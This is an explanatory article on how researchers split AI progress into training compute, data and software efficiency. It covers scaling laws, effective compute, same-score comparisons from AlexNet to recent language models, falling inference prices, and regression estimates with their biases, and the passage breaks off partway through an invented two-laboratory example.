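# Attributing AI progress to compute, data and algorithms, and using the result to forecast

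## Compute, data, algorithms and effective compute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2010, and researchers usually trace the improvement to three inputs: more computation spent on training, more and better data, and better algorithms. In a small literature, researchers try to estimate how much each input contributed. Forecasters use these estimates to project when AI will reach later milestones, such as doing most of the practical work of AI research. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists the same inputs and notes that algorithms had been the hardest to quantify. Computation can be counted directly, but researchers quantify better algorithms by converting them into an equivalent amount of computation, and most attributions depend on how that conversion works.

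### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A current AI model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run examples through the function, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer is the next token.

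Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for language models gives it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out the correction afterwards takes about four more operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the training compute as 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) counts only the active parameters for these models.

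The figure covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the fine-tuning that follows. It excludes the experiments that led up to the final run, which can change which model appears to have used more compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers held back from training. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. At 1/4, the loss would be 1.39. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

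A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. In its simplest form,

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and k and a are constants fitted to real training runs. If a is 0.05, ten times more compute removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what remains. Because equal multiples of compute buy equal proportional improvements, nearly everyone in this field works in logarithms.

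*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the evidence for these laws has grown. Hestness and colleagues found fairly smooth power laws in translation, language modelling and image classification in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues followed the trend for language models across six orders of magnitude in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised the coefficients in 2022. Few people care about loss for its own sake, but Owen (2024), also cited there, found that average performance across many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) is fairly predictable from compute.

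### How a better method shifts the curve

In a hypothetical example, an old training method gains 10 points on a capability score for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method scores higher at every compute budget.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 30 | 37 |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 47 |
| 10²⁵ | 50 | 57 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP the new method scores 47. A developer using the old method would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same score, since a fivefold increase in compute adds 10 × log₁₀ 5, or 7 points. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the new method shifts the whole line left by a factor of five.

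That factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) explain how to calculate it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the improvement and then with it. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved method would need to match the better result. The gain is C′/C.

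C′ is hard to estimate because usually nobody has trained the old method at that size. One option is to extrapolate a scaling law. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a bigger model without the improvement that still performed worse, which gives only a lower bound. For instance, Toolformer, a small language model that can call on a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times its training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

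The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, but there was no gain on many ordinary language benchmarks. The gain can vary with the size of the training run too, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a constant like the 5 in the example above.

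Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method in the table has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old method. Hernandez and Brown had earlier used the idea to ask what it would have taken to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models, with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". Compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over those years. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured in image recognition to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute.

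Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, doesn't fit the definition well. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a given level of ability. But Epoch AI points out that it doesn't let a developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP train a more capable model with another 10²⁵. The apparent saving comes from a bigger model whose training compute usually isn't counted.

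### The accounting identity

Write C for training compute, G for the compute-equivalent gain of current methods over the reference method, and E for effective compute. Then E = G × C, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln E = ln G + ln C

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of training compute

Growth in G is software progress, meaning every reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, whatever the cause. If training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, because the growth factors multiply and their logarithms add (1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485, which is ln 12). After three years, effective compute has grown 1,728-fold, the product of 64-fold growth in training compute and 27-fold growth in software efficiency.

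Both rates are close to published ones. Shah and colleagues cite growth of about 4x a year in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2010 and 2024. For language-model pretraining, they cite evidence that the compute needed for fixed performance halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8x a year. The compute figure is much more certain than the software figure, because Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, including post-training, is now 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x.

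### Where data goes

Data is one of the three inputs, but the identity has only two terms. Data is part of both, so the word "data" has caused a good deal of confusion.

Training compute already accounts for the quantity of data. Tokens are a factor in the rule of thumb, so doubling the tokens without changing the model's size doubles C, and crediting "more data" separately would count the same increase twice. Improvements in data quality count towards G instead, because a developer who filters junk out of a collection of web pages, or adds well-made synthetic exercises, can get a better model without increasing C.

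For this reason Epoch AI now prefers "software progress" and considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for all of G. Strictly, algorithmic progress covers only architectures, optimizers and training methods. Many papers use that phrase, or a similar one, for all of G. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines "algorithmic efficiency" by the compute budget needed for a given level of performance, and cleaner data would lower that budget just as a better optimizer would.

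The improvement from DeepMind's Gopher to its successor, Chinchilla, is awkward to classify as either data or algorithmic progress. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 6.3 × 10²³ and 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the same, yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model. It had more data, but the gain counts as algorithmic because DeepMind had improved the method for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and tokens.

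### A residual, as in growth economics

Economists have lived with this kind of bookkeeping since 1957, when Robert Solow split the growth of output into a part due to capital, a part due to labour and whatever was left over:

residual growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

where a is capital's share of income. The leftover has the name total factor productivity. RAND, a research organisation, describes it as unexplained growth and also as the generally preferred proxy for pure technological progress. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) treats it as a black box. Both descriptions fit software efficiency, because in practice researchers get it by subtraction, as ln G = ln E − ln C. Whatever raises measured capability without raising recorded compute ends up in G. That includes a cleverer optimizer and cleaner data, and also training aimed narrowly at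 the benchmark.

Errors in compute estimates also end up in the estimate of software progress. Developers often publish no compute figure, so Epoch AI estimates one from the model's size and data, its hardware, its cost or even its benchmark scores. *Notable AI models*, Our World in Data's republication of Epoch AI's database, gives 90 percent error bounds of a factor of 3 either way for estimates that Epoch AI marks "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". At the 3x annual rate, overstating an old model's compute by a factor of 3 is enough to add a year of software progress that didn't happen.

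The analogy with Solow has limits. Economic output is measured in dollars, but capability has no natural unit, so researchers estimate E from the reference method's scaling curve, and any error in the curve carries over into the residual. However, AI researchers can retrain models using methods from 2017, while economists can't rerun the economy of the 1950s.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) apply growth accounting to the AI industry itself. They estimate that raw AI compute capacity in the United States grew over 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew over 2,000 percent a year. These rates are roughly 3x and 21x, which leaves a factor of about 7 for the quality adjustments. Their measure of output includes running models for customers as well as training them, so this factor is not an estimate of G.

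### How fast compute is growing

Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026 that the training compute of notable models (for example, those that set a record or were widely used) has grown about 4.3x a year since 2010. Over sixteen years, that compounds to roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. The rate depends on which models are included. An older Epoch AI regression on 428 notable models gave 4.7x a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3x to 5.2x, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models alone.

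Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x a year, close to the observed rate.

The largest compute estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said this was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs. When Epoch AI's older table ended in September 2025, the largest estimate was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The known record therefore less than doubled in fourteen months, whereas growth at 5x a year would have multiplied it by more than six. This may be a slowdown, but the data are too thin to tell, because about half of the 1,102 notable models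 have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

Chip supply is easier to track. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Total installed capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training runs grow 4x or 5x a year while chip supply grows 2.5x, they must take an ever larger share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely. There has been room for this so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

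### Why anyone wants the split

Suppose a shortage of chips or investor funding cuts the growth of training compute from 4x to 2x a year. If software efficiency keeps growing 3x a year, effective compute grows 6x a year instead of 12x, and a thousandfold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 2.8. A forecaster who had attributed all 12x to compute would expect a much larger slowdown, and one who had attributed it all to software would expect none. All three attributions fit the original 12x growth rate, so forecasters can't use that rate alone to choose between them.

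The same arithmetic helps estimate how long the present pace can last. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who examined power, chips, data and the time each training step takes, and judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP technically feasible by 2030. That is about 210 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, a gap that growth of 4x a year would close in just under four years. Shah and colleagues find software progress harder to forecast, but they see no clear reason for its pace to change if the other inputs keep growing.

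Regulators can also use the split. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, so a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute will eventually stop covering it.

These calculations assume that one term can change while the other stays fixed. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, or if the methods help only in large training runs, then slower growth in compute will also slow software progress.

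## Comparing models that reach the same score

The most direct way to measure software progress is to find models that perform equally well and compare how much compute each one took to train. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 70 percent on some benchmark.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release, with the training compute of each.
3. Keep the first model, and after that only models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list.
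4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly rate of software progress.

If the line falls by a factor of 10 in two years, software efficiency grew by √10, or about 3.2x, a year.

Unlike most calculations of a compute-equivalent gain, a same-score comparison needs no extrapolation, because someone has already trained the model that uses less compute. The two approaches give the same number if the new method shifts the whole scaling curve by a constant factor. They differ when the gain grows with scale, because a same-score comparison only measures the gain at levels the old methods had already reached. It is therefore a good measure of how fast followers can catch up with a known capability, but a weaker guide to how much improved methods help the largest new models.

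### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown got their 25-fold and later figures for image recognition this way. They started with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test images (its "top-5" accuracy). They then trained later networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to do at least as well. To get this count, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the training set (an epoch) and by the number of epochs.

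OpenAI, where both of them worked, published the record-setting networks with dates. Converted to FLOP, the list is:

| Network | Date | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 270 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 13 | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 10 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 | 44x |

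A line through the natural logarithms of the six reductions has a slope of 0.53 a year. Since e^0.53 is 1.7, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 1.7 each year, or by half every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have become 11x more efficient over the same seven years.

The networks used less total computation than AlexNet to reach the same score, but for different reasons. GoogLeNet needed 11x fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took 2.6x more computation. The first ShuffleNet needed 3.8x fewer epochs and 5.5x less computation per epoch. EfficientNet needed 22x fewer epochs and half the computation per epoch.

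This comparison is about as well controlled as the method allows. Hernandez and Brown measured most of the training runs themselves, and every network learned from the same photographs, so better data can't explain the gain. Even so, some of their choices affected the result a lot. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. Had its developers stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of each adjustment as training goes on), which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by 2–4x with little effect on their final accuracy.

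The table also includes only the compute for each model's final training run, so it omits the compute used in the automated search over network designs that produced EfficientNet.

The compute needed fell at quite different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, OpenAI found that the 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a 2014 system while using 61x less compute, a reduction of 3.9x a year. At a higher translation score, the reduction was 9x in about one year.

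### The same procedure with language models

Outsiders can't repeat the training of large language models, so they have to work from published scores and estimated compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their main estimate of software progress is statistical, but in an appendix they check it by direct observation. They take a band of the scale 0.3 units wide and find the first model in it with a compute estimate. If at least three later models in the band set new lows for compute, they fit a line through those models.

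They repeated this for ten bands. The median reduction was about 10x a year, and the range was 2x to 400x. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable", and overlapping bands can give very different results. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300x a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which overlaps two-thirds of it, gives 10x.

For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the procedure gives a median fall of 16x a year in the compute needed to reach a given score, across twelve score levels. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI's database. An average weighted toward the levels with more data gives 57x a year, and the estimate for one level is about 30,000x a year. Epoch AI suggests treating figures like this last one as outliers and looking at the median, but concedes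 that they undermine trust in the whole approach.

Epoch AI's own example gives a slower rate of progress and is easier to follow. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Because the two models' scores differ, Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute would have produced the same improvement. The answer is 2–5x a year. Even with such a simple comparison, the estimate is very uncertain, since over five years 2x a year compounds to 32x and 5x a year to more than 3,000x.

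### How the lines go wrong

Ho and colleagues use Grok 4 and GPT-5 to warn about their own procedure. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. About a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well and used roughly 5x less training compute. A line through these two points implies that the compute needed for this performance falls by a factor of 5 each month, or about 244 million (5¹²) over a year.

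The 5x improvement appears because xAI and OpenAI had different methods and different amounts of compute, and xAI happened to release first, not because anyone discovered a 5x improvement that month. If GPT-5 had come out a month before Grok 4, step 3 would have removed Grok 4, and the pair would have shown no progress. The procedure treats the whole industry as one developer with one stock of methods, so it can count a gap between two companies as progress over time.

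Short intervals make this worse. In OpenAI's older list, a retrained version of its Dota 2 player matched the original with 5x less compute after three months. That is 625x when annualised, though nobody would have expected three more fivefold gains in the next nine months. The AlexNet line avoids the problem by covering seven years. Language-model benchmarks rarely last that long before the best models get nearly everything right, so many of the lines cover a year or less and have only a few points.

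Errors in compute estimates also matter more on short lines. If the estimate for the later of a line's two models is 3x too low, the calculated rate is 3x too high when the models are a year apart, but only 1.17x too high when they are seven years apart. These errors don't cancel out, because step 3 keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so an underestimate can put a model on the line and an overestimate usually takes it off. Models with no compute estimate never appear.

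Models with equal scores may not be equally capable, because developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them. If a new model matches an old one on a test it was trained for, the procedure records a reduction in compute that wouldn't show up in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't, using only benchmarks created since 2024. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p-values between 0.1 and 0.37).

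That is mildly reassuring, but 0.12 units still equals a factor of two in training compute under the paper's main conversion between capability and compute. If only the newer models had the advantage, it would double a measured gain.

Finally, newer models use more computation to answer questions. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can match an older model's score with less training. The procedure counts the reduction in training compute but ignores the extra computation for each answer.

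### The falling price of running a model

Prices do include that cost, and they are much easier to find than training compute. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score has only recently become possible. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, it falls 75x a year at first and 4.7x a year after two years. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. One explanation they offer is that a company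 can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better methods.

People often quote figures like these as evidence of algorithmic progress, but the price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can move in opposite directions. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as many tokens, training compute doubles by the usual rule of thumb, but each answer takes about half as much computation because the model is half the size. If the smaller model scores as well as the old one, progress looks large when measured by price and negative when measured by training compute.

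Training and inference efficiency can also improve at similar rates. OpenAI found that after five years, ShuffleNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with 18x less computation at inference. That is a doubling of efficiency every 15 months, close to the 16 months for training. The dollar cost of training can fall by more than the computation does. Hernandez and Brown measured a 10x fall in the training FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a later image network. Entrants in a public contest called DAWNBench cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, helped by cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

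Price series differ from one another as much as training estimates do. In an earlier series from Epoch AI, prices fell by 9x to 900x a year depending on the performance level, and by 40x a year for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. The series used prices per token, which don't account for newer models often using many more tokens per answer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and finds a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7x, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1x to 2.4x. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates how price varies with capability across the whole market, including the many models that nobody would choose on cost alone. Existing models' prices barely moved, so nearly all of the decline came from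 new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Zhu did not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but the data for that analysis cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13x figure.

Zhu also checked the effect of contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs of it. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under one common correction for measurement error it cut the estimated rate of decline by 0.40 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.5 a year. Zhu concludes that a scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong. Same-score comparisons are open to the same error, because they depend on a given score meaning the same thing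 for a 2023 model and a 2026 one.

### Similar figures that measure different things

Several well-known estimates fall between 3x and 4x a year, but the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them describe different things.

One estimate, from older work at Epoch AI, puts algorithmic progress in language-model pretraining at 2.8x a year. The essay's author thinks much of this comes from two changes whose benefits grew as training runs got bigger, the Transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. A developer who made both changes once and then only bought more chips would still seem to be making algorithmic progress every year.

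Another estimate, of about 4x a year, is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei included ways of running models more efficiently on the hardware, and the essay's author suspects that this leads to double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them all cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then get the share back up to 60 percent, they might fairly call that a 1.5x gain. But an outsider who has already credited the company with all its new chips would be counting the same improvement twice.

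The remaining figure measures how fast the price of running models is falling. Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5–10x a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware, the decline was about 3x a year. The essay's author accepts this estimate and attributes most of the decline to distilling large models into small ones. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't help much in forecasting how fast the cost of training a new frontier model will fall.

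The essay's closing comparison shows how much the definitions matter. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trained a model for $73 that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost fell 600-fold, or 2.5x a year. The author, who says they have no experience training language models, guesses that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data.

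Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so if these guesses are right, software progress was 40x over the seven years, or 1.7x a year. Algorithmic progress in the strict sense, which excludes data, was 5x, or about 1.3x a year. Treating the whole fall in cost as software progress would overstate software progress 15-fold.

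## Fitting a scaling law to many past models

A same-score comparison discards most of the available models because it uses only those that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. Regression uses the rest as well. An analyst writes a formula for a model's loss based on its size, training data and publication date, then finds the constants that best fit a few hundred past models. The constants attached to the date measure software progress.

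### Adding the date to a scaling law

The usual starting point is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla in 2022:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, L₀ is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Doubling the data removes 23 percent of the third term if β is 0.37, but only 2.7 percent if β is 0.04.

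This formula describes a single training method. To let methods improve, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, replace N and D with effective quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. If g_D is 0.69, each token is worth twice as much as a year earlier. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

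L = L₀ + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α × g_N, and β_year is β × g_D. The analyst knows L, N, D and Y for every model in the dataset, and the regression estimates everything else. Dividing then recovers the growth rates, since g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute at a fixed physical budget:

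g = α_year/α + β_year/β

doubling time = ln 2 / g

In their first version, Ho and colleagues estimated α at 0.068, α_year at 0.004, β at 0.040 and β_year at 0.036. These estimates give g = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year. Software efficiency therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year and doubles every 8.7 months.

Both parts of g are ratios with a scaling exponent in the denominator. If the regression underestimates how much extra data helps, matching a year's improvement appears to take more data, so software progress looks faster. Halving β doubles the second part of g if β_year stays the same.

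The formula also makes three doubtful assumptions: that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, that methods improve at a steady rate, and that an improvement helps by the same factor in small and large training runs.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced the approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), using an extended collection of 124 published ImageNet classifiers. They predicted top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is right. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, they used S-shaped curves instead of power laws:

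accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

effective compute = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Effective data has the same form as effective compute, and because the formula multiplies the two, a shortage of either limits accuracy.

They estimated α_year at 0.159 and α_compute at 0.154. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to adding 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, to ln(compute), which means multiplying compute by 2.8. That implies a doubling time of about 8 months, close to their published estimate of 9 months. Their 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or from 8x down to 1.4x a year. The matching coefficient for data was small and not statistically significant, so they found no clear sign that newer classifiers made better use of a given number of images.

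Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured on the same photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute much of the difference to the choice of target. Early methods could have reached a target that later became easy, such as matching AlexNet, with a little more compute, so the measured gain is small. If the target is a recent record, early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute, so the gain is huge. They calculate that this choice alone can change the measured rate by a factor of about ten.

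Regression needs no target, and it uses each model at the size its developers chose, which is fairer to methods that only help in large training runs. But the result depends on the formula and on limited data. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add mild prior assumptions about the coefficients, because without them about 5 percent of their resampled datasets gave unrealistic estimates of the effect of data.

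### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the method to language models' loss on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Of these, 231 had all the figures needed for the formula, and their training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. The main analysis kept at most three models from any one paper.

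They compared about 90 variants of the formula by fitting each one to all the models but one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. The variant they chose sets L₀ to zero, because the data were too weak to estimate a floor. It explains about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out results.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues released the first version of their paper in March 2024 and published a revised one at the NeurIPS conference later that year. In every version, the main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, which is the source of the widely cited figure of 2.8x a year. The intervals around this estimate differ a good deal between versions.

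| Version | Formula | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Preferred | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) |
| First | Ten best | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9x (1.6x–256x) |
| Conference | Preferred | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9x (2.1x–12x) |
| Conference | All variants shown | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 3.0x (1.4x–133x) |

The intervals for a single formula come from resampling the models 100 times and refitting the formula each time, so they only cover the uncertainty from which models happen to be in the dataset. Pooling several formulas adds some of the uncertainty about which one is right, and raises the upper end of the yearly gain from about 6x or 12x to more than 100x. The conference version calls the widest range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, a 95 percent interval in its results but a 90 percent interval in an appendix. Epoch AI reports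 that Parker Whitfill, an economist whose criticism of the method is discussed below, found a bug in the code, though fixing it didn't change the numbers much.

The estimate of the total rate is more stable than the estimates of its two parts. In the first version, neither α_year nor β_year differed significantly from zero, but when resampling raised one, it lowered the other, so their combined effect stayed positive. The point estimates attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data, but Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to better use of parameters.

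The total also depends on how the data are counted. The main analysis uses the size of the training set. Counting every token the model saw, including repeats, and dropping about 90 models with no record of how often the data were repeated reduced the doubling time to 3.5 months, or 11x a year. Keeping those models and assuming a single pass through the data gave a doubling time of 9.1 months, or 2.5x a year.

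Ho and colleagues call their result algorithmic progress, but it is closer to software progress in pretraining. Their regression can't separate the effect of learning more from each token from the effect of using better tokens, and it can't always separate better tokens from tokens that are more relevant to the test. In one reimplementation of GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a year of progress lowers it by around 10 percent in Ho and colleagues' main estimates, so this change was equivalent to between three and four years of progress. They expect the problem to affect only a few models, including GPT-2.

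Extrapolating the estimated rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency. Nothing in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and later experiments with old methods give reason to doubt that so many separate innovations produced the estimated gain. Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period. The paper also converts these results into percentage shares, which takes a further calculation.

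### Compute and the calendar rise together

The regression has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, even though compute rose throughout the period. Suppose every developer increased training compute by exactly 4x a year, and the logarithm of loss fell by 0.20 a year. If each unit of ln(compute) lowers log loss by 0.10, compute explains 0.139 of the yearly fall, and the remaining 0.061 implies software progress of 1.8x a year. If each unit lowers it by only 0.05, compute explains 0.069, and the remaining 0.131 implies software progress of 14x a year. Both values for the effect of compute, and every value between them, fit the data perfectly.

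Real data aren't quite this bad, because some developers train small models late and others train large models early. These departures from the trend allow the regression to estimate the effect of compute. The estimate is sound only if the reasons for these departures are unrelated to how good the developers' methods are.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they probably do. Laboratories test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run, so compute depends partly on the quality of the methods. To see the consequences, Whitfill simplifies the formula by dropping the floor and the parameter term:

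ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

The new symbol, ε, measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that date. Analysts can't observe ε, so the regression omits it. If laboratories with high ε also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their better methods to the data. It then overestimates β and underestimates software progress. If laboratories with high ε use less data, both errors are reversed.

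An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two laboratories each train one model in 2020 and one in 2022. A tenfold increase in compute always adds 10 points to a capability score. Both laboratories' methods become ten times more efficient over the two years, which also adds 10 points. The stronger laboratory's methods are always worth 5 points more than the weaker one's.

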